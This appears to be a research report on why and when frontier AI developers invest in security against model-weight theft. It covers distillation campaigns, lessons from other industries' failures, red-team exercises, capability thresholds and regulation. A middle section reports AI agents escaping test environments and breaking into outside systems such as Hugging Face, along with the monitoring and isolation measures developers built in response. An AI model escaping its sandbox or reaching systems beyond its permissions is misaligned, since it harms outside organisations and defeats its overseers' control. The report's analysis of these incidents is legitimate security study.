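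Soon after Anthropic's announcement, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identified the Chinese models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* added that Anthropic's restrictions had reportedly pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

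Böhme and Moore's weakest link model would predict this if applied to whole companies instead of the parts of one system. If the distillers moved to other American developers, Anthropic's reform protected Anthropic but did little for American developers as a group.

The evidence for the move is fairly weak, however. It comes from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or account records to support it. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models by distillation. OpenAI was also a target long before October. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in the first week of July and links a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Chinese developers might have turned to Astra in the autumn simply because it was new and very capable.

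OpenAI stopped that campaign within a month. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that requests jumped to 16,000 on 24 and 25 July and came from more than 4,000 users. Users averaged about four requests each, so none of them would have stood out. OpenAI then traced the activity to a network of over 15,000 users, which it said it had fully disrupted by 28 July. If the later reports about Astra are correct, the disruption did not keep Moonshot away for long.

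In November OpenAI announced stronger protection for its models' reasoning, which it had tested with automated attackers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

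OpenAI ran these tests itself, and real distillers may think of methods that its automated attackers did not. They can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would succeed 2,000 times.

Even so, both developers appear to have learned a good deal. They found out what distillers valued most, focused on protecting it, and measured the result. But the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024, so this progress took almost two years and many millions of requests. A developer trying to learn from weight theft could not count on nearly as much time or evidence. The reforms also did not recover anything the distillers had already collected.

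### Reforms after the agent incidents of 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI treated the incident as a problem of both security and model behaviour. In August it announced isolated testing environments and extra monitoring for its more capable models, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI said it now monitored Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

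OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and a week later reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, the earliest in April. Critics in Congress noted in a letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

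Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the changes the company made after its incidents. It had been relying mainly on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment, and decided that it needed several. It stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. Before restarting its tests, it moved the riskiest ones to more strongly isolated systems. It also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

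Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. It halted the higher-risk tasks for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic kept some high-risk tasks on hold until someone could review them or an improved classifier was ready.

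Because the incidents had happened in environments run by other organisations, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to new rules. Testers should:

- cut off internet access by default, and check this before every test
- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision
- make sure that the task has a solution
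- tell the model exactly what it may and may not do
- monitor each test as it happens, and stop any that goes beyond its limits

In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and said it had added tests specifically for this behaviour.

#### The 150 engineers

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the move was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, before it knew of any of the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to them.

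| Effort that began in April | Response to the July disclosures |
|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data | Automatic blocking of attempts to leave a test |
| Outgoing traffic from computing clusters blocked by default | Stronger isolation for the riskiest tests |
| About 150 product engineers reassigned, and most new features paused | Hacking tests and some training paused |
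| Closer monitoring of the company's own machines | New rules for outside testers |

The changes most relevant to weight theft are therefore in the first column. One of the reasons Anthropic gave for acting in April was that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company evidently began protecting the model before anyone had stolen it. It required each team to meet strict conditions before returning to normal work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

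But the effort missed the weakness that mattered in July. Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. This supports Böhme and Moore's argument that even a careful defender will guess wrong about some threats and should be ready to adjust. It is less reassuring for other people, because Anthropic learned of its mistake through incidents on their systems.

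Measures that contain AI agents overlap with measures that protect weights. A cluster that blocks outgoing traffic by default makes it harder for a model to reach the internet and for an intruder to copy weights out. Spending prompted by an agent incident can therefore also make weight theft less likely, though it does much less to prevent theft by an employee who already has permission to handle the weights.

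### Money, secrecy and the companies' own accounts

None of these accounts shows how much the developers spent. The closest figure is the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned. If each costs the company $500,000 a year, an invented but plausible number, reassigning them for three months would cost about $19 million. That is roughly 0.1% of what Anthropic would earn in that time at its reported summer rate of more than $65 billion a year. The estimate leaves out new equipment, the researchers who also changed jobs, and the income lost from features Anthropic didn't build. The lost income could easily be the largest cost.

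Security spending would have grown even without incidents, because the companies were becoming richer and their models more dangerous. A general increase in spending after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident caused it. A reform that closely matches what went wrong, such as Anthropic's rules for outside testers, is much stronger evidence that the incident caused the change.

Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who choose which incidents to publicise. They have more reason to publicise an incident when they have reforms to announce, so incidents probably lead to reform less often than the public cases suggest. Outside reviews can help. ITPro reports that METR independently reviewed OpenAI's July incident, and that Anthropic planned to work with METR on a review of its own.

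The forum intrusion is the incident most like a theft of weights, because an outsider secretly copied something valuable that OpenAI could not take back. It also has the least evidence of reform, and the public might never have heard of it if two people had not spoken to a newspaper. The results of distillation and the agent incidents are better documented, but developers had detailed records of those incidents and good reason to expect more of them.

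## Learning from other organisations' breaches, near misses and exercises

Anthropic found its models' intrusions into outside systems because OpenAI had published an account of a similar intrusion. A developer might likewise learn to protect its weights without first losing them, by studying other organisations' losses and its own near misses, or by hiring people to try to steal the weights.

### Other organisations' failures

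The best-known evidence that organisations learn from one another's failures comes from rocket launches. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied attempts to reach orbit from Sputnik in October 1957 to March 2004. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012) reports 443 failures in 4,663 launches by 36 organisations in nine countries. *Making the Most of Failure*, from strategy+business, reports 426 failures, but either count gives a failure rate between 9% and 10%.

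Madsen and Desai estimated that an organisation's past failures reduced its chance of failing later, while its past successes had no detectable effect. After a year, organisations also retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes.

The study, as quoted by Winnipeg Agilist, also found "strong evidence that organizations learn by observing their own and others' failures". This is encouraging for AI developers, although the theft of a file is much harder to observe than a failed launch.

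SmartBrief's *Why we learn best when others fail* describes a similar finding from a study that followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years. The surgeons learned best from their own successes and other surgeons' failures, and found their own failures much harder to learn from. One possible reason is that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on what those people did. The two studies' findings differ on what organisations or people learn from their own records, but in both, others' failures were useful.

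#### A flaw in the method

Both studies may have reported learning that did not happen. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the standard method, which both studies use and which relates the chance of failure to running totals of past successes and failures. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of random data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. No learning was possible in these data, but the method produced statistically significant effects of experience in most of the sets.

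One cause is that, between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of past successes rises, and each such stretch ends in a failure by definition. The method therefore tends to associate more past successes with failure, and more past failures with success. The second association looks like learning from failure.

The researchers then used a better method to study how the outcome of one liver transplant affected the outcomes of the next few. They found little evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another failure more likely.

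They did not repeat the rocket or surgery studies, and the problem with stretches between failures applies to an organisation's own record, not to its rivals' failures, so those results could still be right. But rockets became more reliable over the decades, and a running total of other organisations' failures can only rise. Unless the analysis fully accounts for general progress, reliability and that total will rise together even if nobody studied anyone else's accidents. It is reasonable to believe that organisations can learn from others' failures, but these studies are a poor guide to how much they learn.

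#### Which failures teach most

Useful lessons tend to come from nearby organisations of the same kind. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American banks became more likely to survive after other banks, or savings institutions called thrifts, got into trouble. Banks learned more from local troubles than from distant ones. They also learned more from banks that nearly failed than from banks that did fail, but learned equally from thrifts' failures and near-failures. A bank that nearly fails and recovers may be more useful to study because its rivals can see what saved it.

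For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a local bank is another developer with similar computing clusters and enemies. Hospital breaches and cryptocurrency thefts are less comparable. For instance, a developer can learn more from the Binance theft about how North Korean hackers deceive engineers than about how to guard a file that never has to leave the building.

Organisations can learn only from the failures they hear about. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows that people who observe only surviving organisations can form false beliefs about good management. The known cases of AI theft are similarly unrepresentative. They include leaks by trusted recipients, criminals who ran up bills and an engineer who appeared on a stage in Beijing. A developer that prepared only for cases like these would be preparing for the thieves who are easiest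 to notice.

#### How much a rival's loss is worth

The worked example with a one-time loss can show the value of hearing about a theft. The odds and the cost of defence stay the same, but in each period the thief now attacks one of five similar developers at random. Each developer starts to defend only when it learns of a theft anywhere in the group. Defending from the start would still cost each developer 20.

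| Share of thefts that become known | Cost of waiting, loss of 100 | Cost of waiting, loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| Half | 19.5 | 34.9 |
| None | 27.9 | 55.8 |

With a loss of 100, sharing news of thefts makes waiting cheaper for each developer than defending from the start. With a loss of 200, sharing cuts the cost of waiting by more than half, but defending from the start is still cheaper. In both cases, if the thief exists and the developers wait, one of the five usually loses its model before the others act. That first theft can harm people outside the companies, whichever developer suffers it.

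### Near misses

Organisations could learn from a near miss before any of them suffers a breach, but only if they recognise the near miss. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its rocket boosters. The mission continued normally and NASA did little to investigate, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Early the next year foam broke off during a launch of Columbia, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

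Desai's explanation is that NASA regarded the Atlantis flight as a success. He and Madsen found that launch organisations in general learned little from near misses and small failures.

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this reaction in experiments. In one, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide each day whether to drive on. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half the participants that the rover had already driven safely through several storms, and the others nothing about its past.

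About three-quarters of the first group drove on, compared with 13% of the second. Both groups knew that the chance of wheel failure was 40%, but the first was much more comfortable with it. Because the participants knew the risk, the rover's earlier luck should not have changed their decision. That luck would have been some evidence of safety if nobody had known how dangerous driving was.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. Their studies involved hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

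This may explain why Kim and Miner found near-failures so instructive while Madsen and Desai did not. A near-failure is obvious when a bank is on the edge of collapse, but easy to mistake for success when a shuttle completes its mission.

If an intruder reaches an AI developer's staff forum but not its model weights, executives can tell the board that the defences around the weights held, or that an outsider spent weeks learning which employees had access to them. The board would probably approve more money for security after hearing the second account. METR took the second view of its two incidents in 2026, neither of which exposed any weights.

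#### The danger of a small sample

Even an organisation that recognises a near miss may learn the wrong thing from it. In *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, Kim, Kim and Miner (2009) studied how often American banks founded between 1984 and 1998 had come close to failing and then recovered. Recoveries improved a bank's chance of survival only after it had been through a certain number of them, and one or two could make failure more likely.

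Kim and colleagues argue that with so few examples, managers credit the recovery to whatever they happened to do beforehand, and then put money into it. They found the same pattern after successes. A manager at a small California bank told them that lending to new immigrants had gone better than anyone expected in the first few years, so the bank continued a strategy the manager later considered risky.

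A developer that has caught a single intruder may conclude that its alarm system works, although the intruder may have been careless. Pooling near misses across the industry would give every developer more cases to learn from than it could safely collect alone.

#### How aviation shares near misses

Airlines have shared reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at TWA.

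In 1976 the American aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, controllers and mechanics use to report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go to the regulator, which can punish the people who write them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and sends warnings about urgent hazards. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reported promptly, though not for accidents or crimes.

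Aviation's reporting system gets around two of the reasons companies hide near misses, embarrassment and fear of punishment, but it would be harder to copy in AI. Thousands of airliners are in the air at any time, so removing the airline's name from a report usually hides which one was involved. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a technical description of a cluster might identify its owner. Publishing a weakness in a developer's defences could also help a thief, whereas publishing a weakness in an aircraft's instructions doesn't make a crash into a mountain more likely.

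### Public investigations

The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and outside experts, that investigated serious cyberattacks for everyone's benefit. In April 2024 it reported on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations.

The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in. With it they could forge proof of a login. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work on government ones. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs for which it had paid extra, and told Microsoft, which had not noticed it.

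The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It compared Microsoft's practices with those of other large cloud companies and made 25 recommendations, many addressed to the whole industry. Any company could read how the attack worked, which safeguards Microsoft lacked and how its rivals handled the same problem. Few victims would have published such an account themselves. Microsoft had suggested a likely explanation for the theft of the key, and did not correct it for months after concluding that it had no evidence for it.

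The case resembles weight theft more closely than most because a state's hackers secretly copied a valuable key and left the original in place. Despite months of work and Microsoft's cooperation, the Board could not establish how or when they took it. Even a thorough investigation may therefore fail to find out how a theft happened, which is the most useful thing for other organisations to learn.

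In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members along with those of its other advisory committees. The Board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

Research on airlines suggests that losing such a body affects how companies learn from failures. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011, found that how quickly they learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored the industry. But the Board was weaker than an aviation regulator because it could not compel companies to give evidence or follow its advice.

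### What AI developers share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to those systems, and capabilities that could be dangerous. They share this information confidentially, which makes it easier to be candid, but outsiders cannot tell whether any member has told the others about a serious breach.

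The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing warnings about threats to AI, modelled on those that banks and power companies use. Government can also bring together information about campaigns against several developers, as the security agencies did in their September 2026 advice on distillation.

The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, which suggests they found the existing arrangements inadequate. Better sharing would mean building trusted systems that connect AI laboratories, the rest of industry and government. A related proposal is for governments to give developers classified intelligence about threats, which could correct the public record's bias towards criminals whose attacks are conspicuous.

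Sharing lessons could leave developers with the same weaknesses. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study businesses can benefit from failure* reports Anne Miner's warning that an industry whose members all adopt the same supposed best practices becomes less varied and more vulnerable when conditions change. If every developer bought the same monitoring software after the same warning, a thief who could defeat it would have a way into all of them. This is a reason to share accounts of attacks more freely than product recommendations, but a weak reason to share nothing, because developers that learn separately may each suffer the same attack.

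### Exercises

Developers don't have to wait for an attack on anyone if they can stage one. Banks do this routinely. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a programme that tests whether a financial firm can withstand an attack like those that real criminals and states carry out. A test has four stages:

1. The firm and its regulators choose the services whose failure would do most damage, such as payments.
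2. A specialist company studies who might attack the firm and how they work, and writes scenarios based on them.
3. A second company acts out the scenarios against the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the security team responds as it would to a real intruder.
4. The testers explain what they did, and the firm agrees with its regulators on a plan to repair the weaknesses.

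The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. European Union law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of what the tests found without naming the firms. Most of the recurring weaknesses are ordinary, such as poor passwords, employees with more access than they need, out-of-date or badly configured software, and monitoring that fails to detect the testers. Firms that have not been tested lately can learn from these summaries what a breach would have taught them, without anyone suffering the losses.

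#### Testing the security of weights

An AI developer could run a similar test by asking the attackers to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights. If they succeeded, the developer would learn which route they took, how long they needed and whether anyone noticed, without losing the real weights.

Developers have published more about their defences than about the results of testing them, although the results would be more informative. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced stricter protection for its weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise access.

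There is also no agreed standard for a demanding test, so a developer can truthfully claim to have passed a red-team exercise after a week's work by two people who were forbidden to contact its staff. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness, although not among the ten most important priorities. Irregular, which helped write the paper, sells red-team tests, so there is reason for caution about the ranking. However, RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, and the banks' experience independently supports the proposal.

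Passing a few tests is weaker evidence of security than it may appear. If testers have a 30% chance of stealing the weights on each attempt, they will fail three times in a row about 34% of the time. Testers also work within the law and to a timetable. They can send a deceptive email or apply for a job, but they will not threaten an engineer's family or spend five years working their way into a trusted position. RAND considered such coercion and long-term infiltration among the routes most relevant to states.

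Tests also go out of date. European banks are tested every three years. On that schedule, a developer that released a model every six months would produce six generations of models between tests, and would probably rebuild much of its infrastructure as well.

#### What an exercise cannot measure

Exercises show which routes an attacker could take, but not how often attackers try. In the original worked example, a lone developer facing a one-time loss of 200 should pay 20 for a defence if the probability that the thief exists is above about 10%, but a red team cannot measure that probability.

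An exercise can measure how easily a thief would succeed, but the result may hardly affect whether a developer should pay for a defence. Suppose an exercise shows that, without the defence, a thief would succeed 40% of the time in each period instead of 20%. Over 20 periods the thief would almost certainly succeed at either rate, so the developer should still pay for the defence if the chance that there is a thief is above 10%. But if the exercise shows that existing measures have already cut the thief's chance of success to 1% per period, that threshold rises to about 55%. An exercise can therefore save a developer money by showing that it is already hard to rob. If the exercise shows that the developer is easy to rob, the developer still needs another source, such as government intelligence, to judge whether anyone is trying.

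### What a borrowed lesson requires

To learn from failure, people and organisations need opportunity, motivation and ability, according to a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues summarised in the Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020). An AI developer's opportunity to learn from someone else's breach depends on disclosure and on whether the victim's situation was similar to its own. Motivation requires the attention of senior people, and ability requires someone with the authority to spend money.

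Developers are least likely to disclose the thefts that matter most, because they may not detect them or may prefer to keep them quiet, as OpenAI did with the intrusion into its staff forum. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe what a company plans to do, but its rivals would learn more from an account of what went wrong.

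How much others can learn from a breach also depends on what the victim discloses. The Space Review describes US Air Force accident reports that separated what happened from why it happened. The public might learn some of the first part, but the Air Force never released the second, and it typically issued only six or seven copies of a report. Secrecy can encourage witnesses to be honest, but it kept other people who might have made the same mistake from learning how to avoid it. Rivals can likewise learn little from a developer that announces only "unauthorised access to some systems".

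Comparable incidents are hardest to find for state attacks on closed weights, because no frontier developer has publicly described such an attack. A detailed account from any developer would be valuable to the others, because they have much in common, including suppliers, software and types of processor. Other industries can teach developers more about attacks that depend on people, such as fake job interviews, than about attacks on specialised AI hardware.

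Organisations are most likely to stop paying attention after a near miss that ended well, or when a rival's breach seems to have an explanation that doesn't apply to them. For example, the Bybit theft was well disclosed and Binance is a similar company, but Binance still fell to a similar attack.

Security chiefs probably have the least authority to spend on the most expensive measures. Anthropic could move 150 engineers and halt some of its training when it decided to, but a security chief elsewhere may have to argue for months of delay because of another organisation's breach. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments should help pay for security that companies cannot justify commercially. If a measure takes years to build, a developer has to commit the money long before any exercise can test it.

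## What can trigger spending before a loss

Some defences take years to build, so a developer that wants them ready in time has to start paying for them before anyone has stolen its weights. The spending therefore needs a trigger other than a breach. That trigger could be a new ability in the developer's own models, a legal duty, or a rule that sets a minimum level of spending.

### Security tied to what a model can do

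A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a developer names in advance. The developer tests each new model for it, and any model that has it must get stronger protection. Security spending then depends on the harm a thief could do, which a company counting only its own losses would overlook.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-documented case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not settled whether the model had crossed the threshold of being able to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise, so it applied the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a label from its own scale rather than RAND's.

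Anthropic had started preparing protections one model earlier, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of the threshold but did better than its predecessors on some of the relevant tests. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to find faults in the first version.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic excluded most state attackers and sophisticated insiders. The commitment therefore covered criminals who might sell or publish the weights, but not the intelligence agencies most likely to keep a copy secret.

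#### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

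In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious projects to find new defences against the best-resourced attackers, but no particular level of protection. Its unconditional commitments therefore do not guarantee that it could stop a state from stealing model weights.

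Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

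Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a serious argument about precautions in general, but a weaker one about protecting weights, because a developer that keeps racing without securing its weights also speeds up anyone who steals them.

So far, thresholds seem to lead to spending when the protections are affordable. Anthropic said in February that its old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and that ASL-3 had proved feasible. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but it did put the protections in place before any known theft. It relaxed its promise to pause, however, and pausing could have cost it far more.

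#### Other developers' thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The threshold seems to have worked as intended, since OpenAI acted before any known theft of the model. OpenAI may also have been more cautious because it had discovered weeks earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

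It is also unclear which attackers OpenAI's framework commits the company to stopping. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, complained that the 2025 version contained no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was almost as critical of Google DeepMind, whose framework, in version 2.0, called for SL2 when a model substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders.

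Thresholds also usually depend on the developer to run the tests and judge the results, and Anthropic found that assessing a model takes longer as it approaches a threshold. A threshold for dangerous abilities may also miss a model that is harmless to the public but very valuable to a rival.

### What the law requires before a theft

Laws can impose duties on every large developer at once, which partly addresses Anthropic's worry about acting alone. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply.

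| | Duties before a theft | Duties after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including how the developer secures unreleased weights | Report the theft within 15 days, if it leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provide adequate cybersecurity, and state which attackers it should stop | Report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days |

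The duties in the middle column can prompt spending before a loss, but California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own level of protection, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent security audit.

The European code goes further. A developer that signs it must aim to stop at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The developer must also test its defences, using outside reviewers if its own expertise falls short. The code does not clearly require protection against the most capable states.

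Requiring developers to report a theft cannot protect the stolen model, but the reports can warn other developers. The reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident, so the requirement has no effect if the developer never notices it.

California's fines for breaching these duties are too small to change a company's decision about an expensive defence, but the EU's are large enough. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or almost $2 billion for the same company.

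RAND reviewed security regimes in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, which have stricter rules than AI. Government agencies and industry bodies there had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they adopted common standards and used rewards and penalties to make compliance worthwhile. Rewards might suit AI developers too. In *Security*, a talk to AI specialists, Thiergart (2025) suggested giving developers cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a given security level.

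The main argument against compulsory standards is that companies may comply without becoming much safer. In Kwon and Johnson's study, hospitals benefited far less from additional proactive spending when the law pushed them into it. A rule requiring developers to prove they could stop a red team would be harder to satisfy without improving security than one requiring them to publish a plan.

### A compulsory minimum

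A simpler rule would require every organisation to spend at least a certain share of its resources on security. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tests this idea in a simulation of ransomware attacks that begins with 5,000 defenders, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers. The defenders' wealth, the ransoms and the recovery costs are based on published data.

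In each round:

1. Each defender invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its expected loss in that round.
2. Each criminal group picks 100 defenders at random and attacks those that seem profitable and that it can afford to attack.
3. A defender that fails to stop an attack pays the ransom and the cost of recovery.

A defender that spends 1% of its resources, about the real average, has a 28% chance of stopping an attack. Each extra dollar raises that chance by less than the one before. About a third of the money goes to equipment that keeps some of its value in later rounds, and the rest has to be spent again.

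When defenders could choose freely, most did nothing in the early rounds, and their average chance of stopping an attack fell almost to zero. The criminals grew rich on weak targets and could then afford to attack stronger ones, and in all 100 runs the defenders ended with nothing.

A compulsory minimum of 1% slowed the criminals but did not stop them, and the defenders still lost everything, mostly through security spending. At 2%, the average chance of stopping an attack rose above 70% within about ten rounds, before the criminals had built up much wealth. The criminals could no longer afford to attack, and the defenders kept a sizeable part of their wealth while spending less on security overall than under the 1% rule. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money.

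The defenders in the free-choice version make no mistakes by their own standards. Each stays poorly protected because that is cheapest for now, but this lets the criminals grow, which harms everyone else. Compulsory insurance did not help, since it moved losses around without discouraging attacks.

However, "perfect play" in this model means looking only one round ahead. A company that could foresee the criminals' growth might invest earlier without being forced to. The time scale is also odd, because the annual inputs make a round roughly a year, and without a minimum the defenders take about 500 rounds to lose half their wealth.

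The most important assumption is that nobody earns anything. Hastings and Sethumadhavan also ran a version without a minimum in which the defenders' wealth grew by at least 1% a round, and this growth outpaced their losses even though their security fell to nothing. Many real companies grow faster than that, so the simulation is poor evidence that 2% is the right figure. The researchers do not claim that the simulation closely represents the real world, and they drew no strong conclusions from the version with growth.

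It is better evidence that one organisation's weak security can endanger others, but the mechanism may not apply to weight theft. The criminals stop because attacks become too expensive, but a state that wants a frontier model does not need each theft to fund the next. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for operations with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years. A spending minimum might keep criminals away from a handful of AI developers, but an attacker with those resources could still afford the theft.

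### What higher security would cost

Whether a trigger works depends partly on how much spending it has to start. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could complete most of the steps it considered urgent within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people read them and preparing for disloyal insiders. Developers do not publish their security levels, but Thiergart's informal impression in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, a few had begun work on SL4, and some were much further behind.

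Nevo gives the clearest published figure for the highest level, writing that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He had in mind data centres that the American government would own and run with private partners. The figure combines the cost of the security with that of the data centre, which would be high in any case. If the total were $20 billion, a developer spending 2% of its $65 billion annual revenue on SL5 facilities would need about 15 years to pay for them.

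Running a finished model securely may be much easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models, which is more optimistic than RAND's judgement two years earlier. But these facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so they would suit national security work better than a service with millions of customers.

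#### Slower research

The biggest drawback of stronger security may be lost time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow both safety research and work on more capable models "a lot". Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that government security clearances take too long for the industry, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

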